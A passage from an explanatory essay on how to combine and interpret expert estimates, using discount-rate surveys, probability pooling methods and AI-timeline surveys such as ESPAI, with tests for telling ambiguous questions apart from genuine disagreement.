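Here r̄ is the mean answer and σ² is the variance of each expert's errors. The formula subtracts a term from the mean because the true rate is still uncertain, and a rate below the mean raises the discount factor more than an equally likely rate above the mean lowers it. This term shrinks as the number of experts grows. The table applies both methods to experts who split evenly between 1% and 7%, so σ is 3 percentage points.

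| What the answers are | Number of experts | Combined rate for 100 years | Present value of $1 million in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical views, combined by Weitzman's method | Any | 1.69% | $184,000 |
| Forecasts with independent errors | 2 | 1.75% | $174,000 |
| Forecasts with independent errors | 12 | 3.63% | $27,000 |
| Forecasts with independent errors | 2,000 | 4.00% | $18,000 |

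With two experts, the methods give nearly the same result, because two forecasts so far apart leave the true rate very uncertain. The results diverge as more experts answer.

Weitzman's method would also be right if one camp knew the true rate and nobody could tell which. The rate would then be equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and the average of the two discount factors would be the expected value of a future dollar. Adding experts to both camps would not show which camp was right.

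Economists learn from much the same data and theories, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Weitzman hadn't asked the economists he surveyed how they reached their answers, so Freeman and Groom could not estimate how closely the errors were related. Instead, they tried several assumptions, the most cautious being that the survey was equivalent to only 12 independent forecasts. Even then, the rate for 400 years was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method.

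The social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more ton, was $15.9 under Weitzman's method and $5.3 with 12 independent forecasts. Treating the spread as ethical disagreement therefore tripled the estimate, although every economist's answer stayed the same. The same change raised the estimated benefits of HS2, a British railway project whose benefits arrive sooner, from £12.9 billion to £21.0 billion.

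The forecasting calculation still assumes that the economists are right on average. If most of them had based their forecasts on the same period of unusually high returns, their forecasts would share an error that adding more economists would not remove.

### Asking for the parts of the rate

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, reduced the ambiguity by asking about the components of the rate separately. They contacted 627 people who had published on discounting, and 185 answered with numbers. Several questions followed a standard formula, the simple Ramsey rule:

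social discount rate = δ + η × g

The first component, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare just because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With the median answers, the formula gives 0.5% + 1 × 1.6% = 2.1%.

| Quantity | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
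| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 8% |
| Loss of value with wealth (η) | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0 | 5 |
| Growth in consumption (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% | 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0% | 6% |
| Recommended social discount rate | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 10% |

Experts differed most, relative to the average answer, about pure time preference, which is largely an ethical matter. Of those experts, 38% put it between 0% and 0.1%, a rate that gives all generations practically equal weight. People can eventually check growth forecasts. In principle, a government could average those forecasts as noisy estimates and treat the answers about time preference as a disagreement over values. Freeman and Groom recommend this kind of mixed approach.

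Only 36 experts recommended exactly the rate implied by the Ramsey rule and their own answers about its components. The implied rates averaged 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average recommended rate. Many experts commented that they had also considered other factors, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of nature. Eighty percent thought the rate should reflect both ethics and expected returns, so most did not belong to a purely ethical or purely forecasting camp.

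Drupp and colleagues also asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. The recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, but 77% of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. So the experts were closer to a workable agreement than their recommended rates suggested.

A rate that most experts can accept is a reasonable compromise for a government that has to choose one. The same method would be much less suitable for a pure forecast, because most economists might be comfortable with a growth forecast of 2% and still be wrong.

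### Combining 1% and 40%

Forecasters who combine probabilities face a similar choice. The simplest method, called a linear pool, is to take the mean of the probabilities. Another is to take the median, which is the middle answer, or the midpoint between the two middle answers if the number of answers is even. A third is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n experts and converting the result back to a probability.

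Suppose four experts give 1%, 1%, 40% and 40%. The mean and the median are both 20.5%. Expressed as odds, 1% is 1/99 ≈ 0.0101 and 40% is 40/60 ≈ 0.667. The geometric mean of the four odds is √(0.0101 × 0.667) ≈ 0.082, which converts back to a probability of 0.082/1.082 ≈ 7.6%.

The table shows what happens if the low answers become more extreme, or if a fifth expert joins the low group.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
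| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 1%, 40%, 40% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 40%, 40% | 20.05% | 20.05% | 2.5% |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 40%, 40% | 16.6% | 1% | 5.1% |

A tenfold change in one expert's estimate, from 1% to 0.1%, barely affects the mean. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to this difference, which is an advantage only if the experts who say 0.1% have good reasons to be so confident. The median is usually a safe way to limit the influence of extreme answers, but when experts form two camps, adding one more expert can move it from one camp to the other.

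The mean is the right choice if one camp has the correct model of the world and nobody knows which. If a model that implies 1% and a model that implies 40% are equally likely to be correct, the probability of the event is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean in a similar situation, where someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust.

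The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether the experts' answers are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Suppose all four experts learn something that triples the odds of the event. The answers of 1% become 2.9%, those of 40% become 66.7%, and the geometric mean of odds rises to 19.8%. Tripling the odds of the original 7.6% also gives 19.8%. With the mean, the order matters. Averaging the updated answers gives 34.8%, but tripling the odds of the original 20.5% gives 43.6%. The mean is consistent only if the experts who said 40% also gain weight, because their view made the evidence more likely.

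All of these arguments assume that the experts were estimating the probability of the same event. If those who said 1% meant human extinction and those who said 40% meant any very bad outcome, they might not disagree, and neither 20.5% nor 7.6% is an estimate of either probability. A useful summary would report 1% for extinction and 40% for the broader event.

### Why the average of good forecasts can be too cautious

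Averaging experts' probabilities for the same event can distort the result even when each expert forecasts well. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters use separate instruments that are each right 80% of the time. Each forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain when her instrument indicates rain and a 20% chance when it doesn't, and both are perfectly calibrated.

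When both say 80%, so does the linear pool. But if the instruments' errors are independent, the actual chance of rain on those days is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

The average is too cautious because each forecaster knows something the other does not. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that this is a general problem with averaging probabilities. Their *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extended the result to forecasts of quantities, where linear pooling tends to make the combined distribution wider. In an example from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pool's variance averages 4.17 but its average squared error is 2.83, so the outcome tends to be closer to the forecast than that variance implies.

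Extremizing can correct for this caution by raising the odds of the combined probability to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In the rain example, 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and squaring them gives 16 to 1, or 94%. The right power depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had read the same instrument, 80% would have been correct, and extremizing would have made the estimate worse.

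*Aggregating forecasts* describes a method by Satopää and colleagues that extremizes the geometric mean of odds by raising it to a power estimated from the data. The method beat the mean and the median on real forecasts, even though those forecasts did not fit its statistical assumptions. Without past outcomes, however, the power is hard to choose. For the four experts above, squaring the odds would turn 7.6% into 0.7%, and nobody has a record of similar catastrophes that could show whether 0.7% is more accurate.

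In practice, simple averages also seem to work as well as more elaborate methods, or better, according to an earlier observation quoted in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017). One reason may be that forecasters are often overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan note that the extra width a linear pool adds can be a useful correction for this. They also point out that ideally one would combine the experts' information instead of their forecasts, but that this is rarely possible.

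### What ESPAI's combined date represents

ESPAI's published dates come from a linear pool. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, which gave a smooth curve showing how that person's probability rises over time. They then averaged the height of all the curves at each date. (Weitzman's "gamma discounting" uses the same family of distributions for another purpose, to describe how answers vary between people.)

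The combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 means that the respondents' probabilities for 2047, read from their fitted curves, average 50%. No respondent needs to have put the chance at 50%, and few may have a curve that looks much like the average.

The fitting step distorts individual forecasts more than the combined one. A gamma distribution can match any two of a respondent's answers exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But when he used more flexible curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

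The choice between the mean and the median matters more. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the average curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents consider FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a minority who still give it a low probability hold the average down. The median curve is steeper because it does not depend on how far the minority is from everyone else. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because many of the curves reach values indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single 0% normally makes the combined answer 0%.

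Forecasters can average dates instead of probabilities. Suppose one expert expects HLMI around 2040 and another around 2060, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two humps and a standard deviation of about 11 years. Averaging the dates by which each expert gives HLMI a particular chance of arriving produces a single hump around 2050 with a standard deviation of 5 years. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging dates gives a sharper forecast and keeps the shape that the experts' distributions share.

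The sharper average is better if both experts are making noisy estimates of the same date, because the truth probably lies between them. It is worse if one of them has the right theory of AI progress, because both experts consider 2050 unlikely. If they mean different things by HLMI, neither way of averaging helps. For ESPAI, a mean of the dates would be useless, since a few respondents gave enormous numbers and the researchers recorded "never" as 100 million years.

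The published date also mixes the two question formats, which gave 17 and 34 years. The combined figure of 24 years depends on about half of the respondents getting each format. If three-quarters had got the fixed-probabilities format, the published date would have been earlier, even though the researchers' beliefs were unchanged. Combining the formats makes sense if they distort people's answers by similar amounts in opposite directions. That is possible, but nothing in the survey shows it.

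Adamczewski gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight in one forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073. He argues that readers will repeat a single headline number whatever the researchers do, and six of the seven papers he found citing either result mentioned only HLMI. He also regards the two questions as different wordings of one question. If he is right, 2073 is a fair summary of inconsistent answers, but if respondents had two different events in mind, it is not a forecast for either event.

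### When a crowd is more accurate than its members

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are probably not accurate forecasters across all the survey's questions. They defend the combined results by noting that, in other contexts, the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate.

The arithmetic behind this defence is simple. For any set of estimates of one number,

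(error of the average)² = average of the squared individual errors − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. The average guess, 105, is off by 5, while the individual guesses are off by 10 to 40. The individual squared errors average 750, and the variance of the guesses is 725. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the average guess.

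The formula guarantees that the squared error of the average is no larger than the average squared error of the guesses, but the average can still be far from the truth. If the true value had been 200, the same guesses would have had an average squared error of 9,750, and their average would have been off by 95, a squared error of 9,025. A crowd's average is accurate only when the errors above and below the truth largely cancel out.

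For averaging to cancel out errors, the estimates must also be of the same quantity. Suppose visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox. Half think they should guess its live weight, which is 600 kilograms, and half think they should guess the weight of its meat after butchering, which is 360 kilograms. With enough visitors, the average will be very close to 480 kilograms, with a tiny statistical uncertainty, but it will be wrong for both the live ox and the meat.

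An error that most forecasters share can remain in the average of a large group, even when the target is clearly defined. ESPAI's forecast of when AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems was more than a decade too late. One such error does not prove a general bias, but if most AI researchers also underestimated progress towards HLMI, surveying more of them would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong date.

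## Tests that separate confusion about a definition from uncertainty

Organizers can often test why estimates conflict before combining them. The easiest test requires only a careful reading of the question. Others require extra questions, a second round of answers or a randomized experiment.

### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified questions

In *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002) distinguish uncertainty about determinate facts from uncertainty that comes from language. Three kinds of linguistic uncertainty matter most for expert estimates.

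A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning and nobody has said which applies, as when "growth" could be real or nominal. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "catastrophe" does. A question is underspecified if it leaves out a detail the answer depends on, such as the temperature of a steel rod or the date by which AI might cause a disaster.

An organizer can fix ambiguity by choosing one meaning and can fix underspecification by adding the missing detail. Vagueness is harder to remove, because any threshold is partly arbitrary. If a catastrophe must kill more than 10% of humanity, a disaster that kills 9.9% does not count, though few people would care about the difference.

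In a 1990 book on uncertainty, Morgan and Henrion wrote that imprecise language is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". The blog post *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* contrasts this with Mark Colyvan's argument that probability theory alone cannot deal adequately with vague terms. Experience with surveys suggests that Morgan and Henrion were too optimistic. LEAP's organizers vetted their questions extensively and still had to drop one.

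### Could a clairvoyant answer the question?

Decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who knows everything that will ever happen but cannot guess what other people mean. A question passes the clairvoyance test if she could answer it without asking for an explanation.

The question "When will AI be as good at mathematics as the best mathematicians?" fails the test. Even someone who knew the future would have to ask whether being good includes choosing which problems are worth studying, whether people may help the AI, and whether it has to match the best mathematicians in every field or only in most.

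Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a forecasting question, does much better. Forecasters predict when an AI system "operating independently" will solve one of these problems, or show that it is undecidable, and have the result published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The clairvoyant could look up the journal's publication date. The problems are also exact. Quanta Magazine explains, for example, that the prize version of the Navier–Stokes problem concerns space that extends indefinitely in all directions, whereas earlier results about fluids, such as one from 2013 involving a cylinder, assumed a boundary.

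She might still hesitate over "independently". OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof after people had chosen the problem and set up the system, and someone could call that help.

The precise wording also makes the question less useful to people who want to know how fast AI is improving, because the answer depends partly on how long a journal takes to publish. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists this trade-off between rigor and relevance first among ten challenges for forecasting tournaments.

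Some quantities fail the test however they are worded. Howard notes in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)* that the clairvoyant cannot provide probabilities. She could say whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but not whether 5% was the right estimate in 2023. Even if she knew every future GDP figure, she couldn't give the output gap until someone told her how to calculate potential output.

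Rewriting a question until it passes the clairvoyant test should narrow the spread of answers if experts were answering different questions, but not if they disagree about the facts. The test checks only the question's wording, so people may still misread a question that passes. LEAP's question about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" progress passes easily, since the clairvoyant could count the votes. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress.

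### How much of the variance comes from the wording

To test how wording affects responses, the organizer randomly assigns each respondent one wording and calculates what share of the total variance in responses lies between the wording groups.

ESPAI's combined forecasts reached 50% after 24 years for the question about tasks (HLMI) and after 93 years for the one about occupations (FAOL). Suppose these were the median answers of two equally large groups. Logarithms are the better scale here, because they stop a few enormous answers from dominating the variance. In base 10, log 24 is 1.380 and log 93 is 1.968. Each is 0.294 from their midpoint, so the variance between the wordings is

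0.294² ≈ 0.086

The share also depends on how much people who read the same wording differ. If their answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, the variance within each wording is 0.25, and the wording accounts for

0.086 / (0.086 + 0.25) ≈ 26%

With a standard deviation of 0.3, the share is 49%. Both standard deviations are assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works. At 0.5, about two-thirds of the answers to the tasks question would lie between 8 and 76 years. At 0.3, the range would be 12 to 48 years. Anyone who has the individual answers can calculate the figure instead of assuming it.

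The share also depends on the experiment's design. In 2023, about 69% of the answers concerned tasks and 31% occupations. With groups of those sizes, the share falls from 26% to 23%, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

A large share does not prove that anyone was confused, since two questions with different correct answers should get different responses. But the gap between tasks and occupations is suspicious because the two events should happen at nearly the same time. For comparison, Grace and colleagues also varied only the format of the question about tasks, which left its meaning unchanged, and the forecasts were 17 and 34 years. By the same calculation, the format accounts for 8% of the variance if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 20% if it is 0.3.

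The ideal experiment would give one group of experts the original question, a second group a paraphrase, and a third a more exact definition. If the answers depend on the wording, even the paraphrase should shift them. If the experts have different quantities in mind, the exact definition should narrow the spread of answers in the third group. If they disagree about the facts, neither change should make much difference.

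The main weakness is that people can read the same wording in different ways, which adds to the variance within that wording and looks like disagreement about the facts. Odd clusters of answers can reveal this confusion. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs, such as funding. They got many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question.

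### Finding out what people mean by "some say"

People don't always know that they use a word differently from their colleagues. Of the 671 researchers asked in ESPAI how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", even though forecasts varied widely. Some may not have known what their colleagues thought, but those who used the term differently would have had no reason to notice the difference.

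Anchoring vignettes reveal such differences without asking about them directly. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then used the same scale to rate five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. The most influential, Alison, supported an opposition candidate who was about to win on the issue. The least influential, Moses, could not vote and suffered in silence.

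Every respondent read about the same Moses, so differences in how they rated him show differences in how they use the scale. Suppose one respondent says she has "some say" and Moses has "a lot of say", while another says she has "little say" and Moses has "no say at all". The first respondent rates herself higher than the second does, yet she places herself below Moses, while the second places herself above him. King and colleagues therefore replaced each person's self-rating with her position relative to the vignettes.

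The 551 Mexican respondents had reported less political say than the 430 Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Correcting the ratings with vignettes reversed the order. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves as having less say than Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. The samples came from only a few provinces in each country, and no objective measure of political influence was available to check the correction. Eyesight can be checked with an eye chart. Slovakians rated their eyesight lower than Chinese respondents did but scored better on the chart, and correcting the ratings with vignettes gave the same ranking as the chart.

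An AI survey could use vignettes to find out what respondents mean by an "extremely bad" outcome. It could describe several futures, such as one in which machines do all the work and governments pay everyone an income, and another in which a dictatorship can never be overthrown, and ask which are extremely bad. If the people who give "extremely bad" a high probability also put more of these futures in that category, some of the spread comes from different standards. If everyone classifies the futures alike and their probabilities still differ, they probably disagree about what will happen. If a respondent's classifications change with the order of the descriptions, she may have no settled standard.

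King and colleagues' correction relies on two assumptions. The first is that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the people in the vignettes. This would be false if they required more influence before saying that they themselves had "a lot of say". The second is that respondents all understand each vignette in the same way. This would be false if some thought a vignette was about influence through elections and others thought it was about personal connections. The second assumption is risky for AI, because one researcher may read a description and picture a controllable tool, while another reads the same description and pictures an agent with its own goals.

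### Answering, discussing and answering again

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", gives experts a chance to discover misunderstandings for themselves. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those bounds. The experts then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss both the evidence and the meaning of the question. They privately answer again, and the organizers average the results.

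In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried the protocol on 14 questions about the near future of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and 58 stayed for the second. The agencies that collect the data had checked the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, and this seemed to have caused large differences between the answers. One was about bleached reefs, and the other was about the number of days the water would be warmer than 28 °C. The facilitator clarified both before the second round.

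The comments participants exchanged were as informative as their estimates. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would see per two-minute survey of a certain reef. The correct answer was 0.14. One participant withdrew an estimate of 60 as a mistake and replaced it with 0.6. Another lowered his estimate to 4 because he had been wrong about where the reef was. The spread of the estimates alone could not have shown that this second change was unrelated to the meaning of the question. Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest improvements on this question mostly to removing ambiguity.

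| Measure | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median error of the groups' estimates (logarithmic scale) | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of the groups' intervals that contained the truth (target 80%) | 69% | 77% |
| Typical width of an individual's interval, as a share of the full range of answers | 20% | 20% |

Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The effect on the groups was small, and only about half of the changes in a group's average brought it closer to the truth. The intervals stayed as wide as before, so the participants were probably uncertain mostly about the reef, not about what the questions meant.

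If experts had understood a question differently, discussing its meaning should bring their answers closer together. But answers also converge when people copy each other. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of copying, since the typical participant changed only three best estimates. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that the protocol averages the answers mathematically and does not force members to agree. This also reduces the pressure to conform.

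Accuracy helps to tell clarification from conformity, because copying a wrong majority makes a person's estimate worse. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked this way. An organizer could send some groups only a clearer version of the question, and send others that version with everyone's estimates. If only the groups that saw the estimates converged, clarification would not be the reason. Hemming and colleagues sent both at once. They also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from asking people to think again.

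If answers hardly move, neither conformity nor an easily corrected misunderstanding can have played a large part. This was the case in both the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe and the later adversarial collaboration.

### Supposing that a disputed fact is true

Conditional questions are better at locating a disagreement about facts. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with 10 superforecasters and 8 experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The participants estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, and how that probability would change if AI could do certain kinds of research.

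The organizers measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If developers use twice as much computing power, and their algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew at least as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

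The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that capable.

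The groups may also have converged because a condition describes the future in more detail, which could clarify the question or make rapid progress easier to imagine. One of the other conditions partly tests this. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long tasks in RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark, because many already expected it by 2027. So the convergence was not just a reaction to being given any condition.

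The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. When asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which did not close the gap. For example, if both groups doubled their estimates, one from 0.4% to 0.8% and the other from 20% to 40%, the gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to about 39.

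The written explanations suggest two reasons for the gap. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so the groups were partly imagining different futures. The superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such upheaval, because of physical limits and human intervention, which is a disagreement about the world. Asking both groups to assume that a precisely described AGI exists would show how much of the gap each reason explains.

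METR calls the results only suggestive. There were so few participants that one or two could have shifted a median considerably, and individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### From the results to the likely cause

Each test leaves room for another explanation, so a diagnosis is safer when several tests support it.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Other explanation to rule out |
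| --- | --- | --- |
| A paraphrase shifts the answers a lot | Framing effect | The paraphrase changed the meaning |
| A more exact definition narrows the spread | Experts had different quantities in mind | The definition left out the most disputed cases |
| Experts use the same exact definition and still differ widely | Disagreement about the facts | Some ambiguity remains |
| Experts with higher estimates also apply a looser standard to the same vignettes | Different standards | They understood the vignettes differently |
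| Answers converge only after experts see each other's estimates | Conformity | They learned something from the estimates |
| Answers converge when everyone supposes that a disputed fact is true | Disagreement about that fact | The condition also clarified the question |
| Best estimates are close, but each expert's range stays wide after clarification | Uncertainty about the facts | Experts widened their ranges to cover several meanings |
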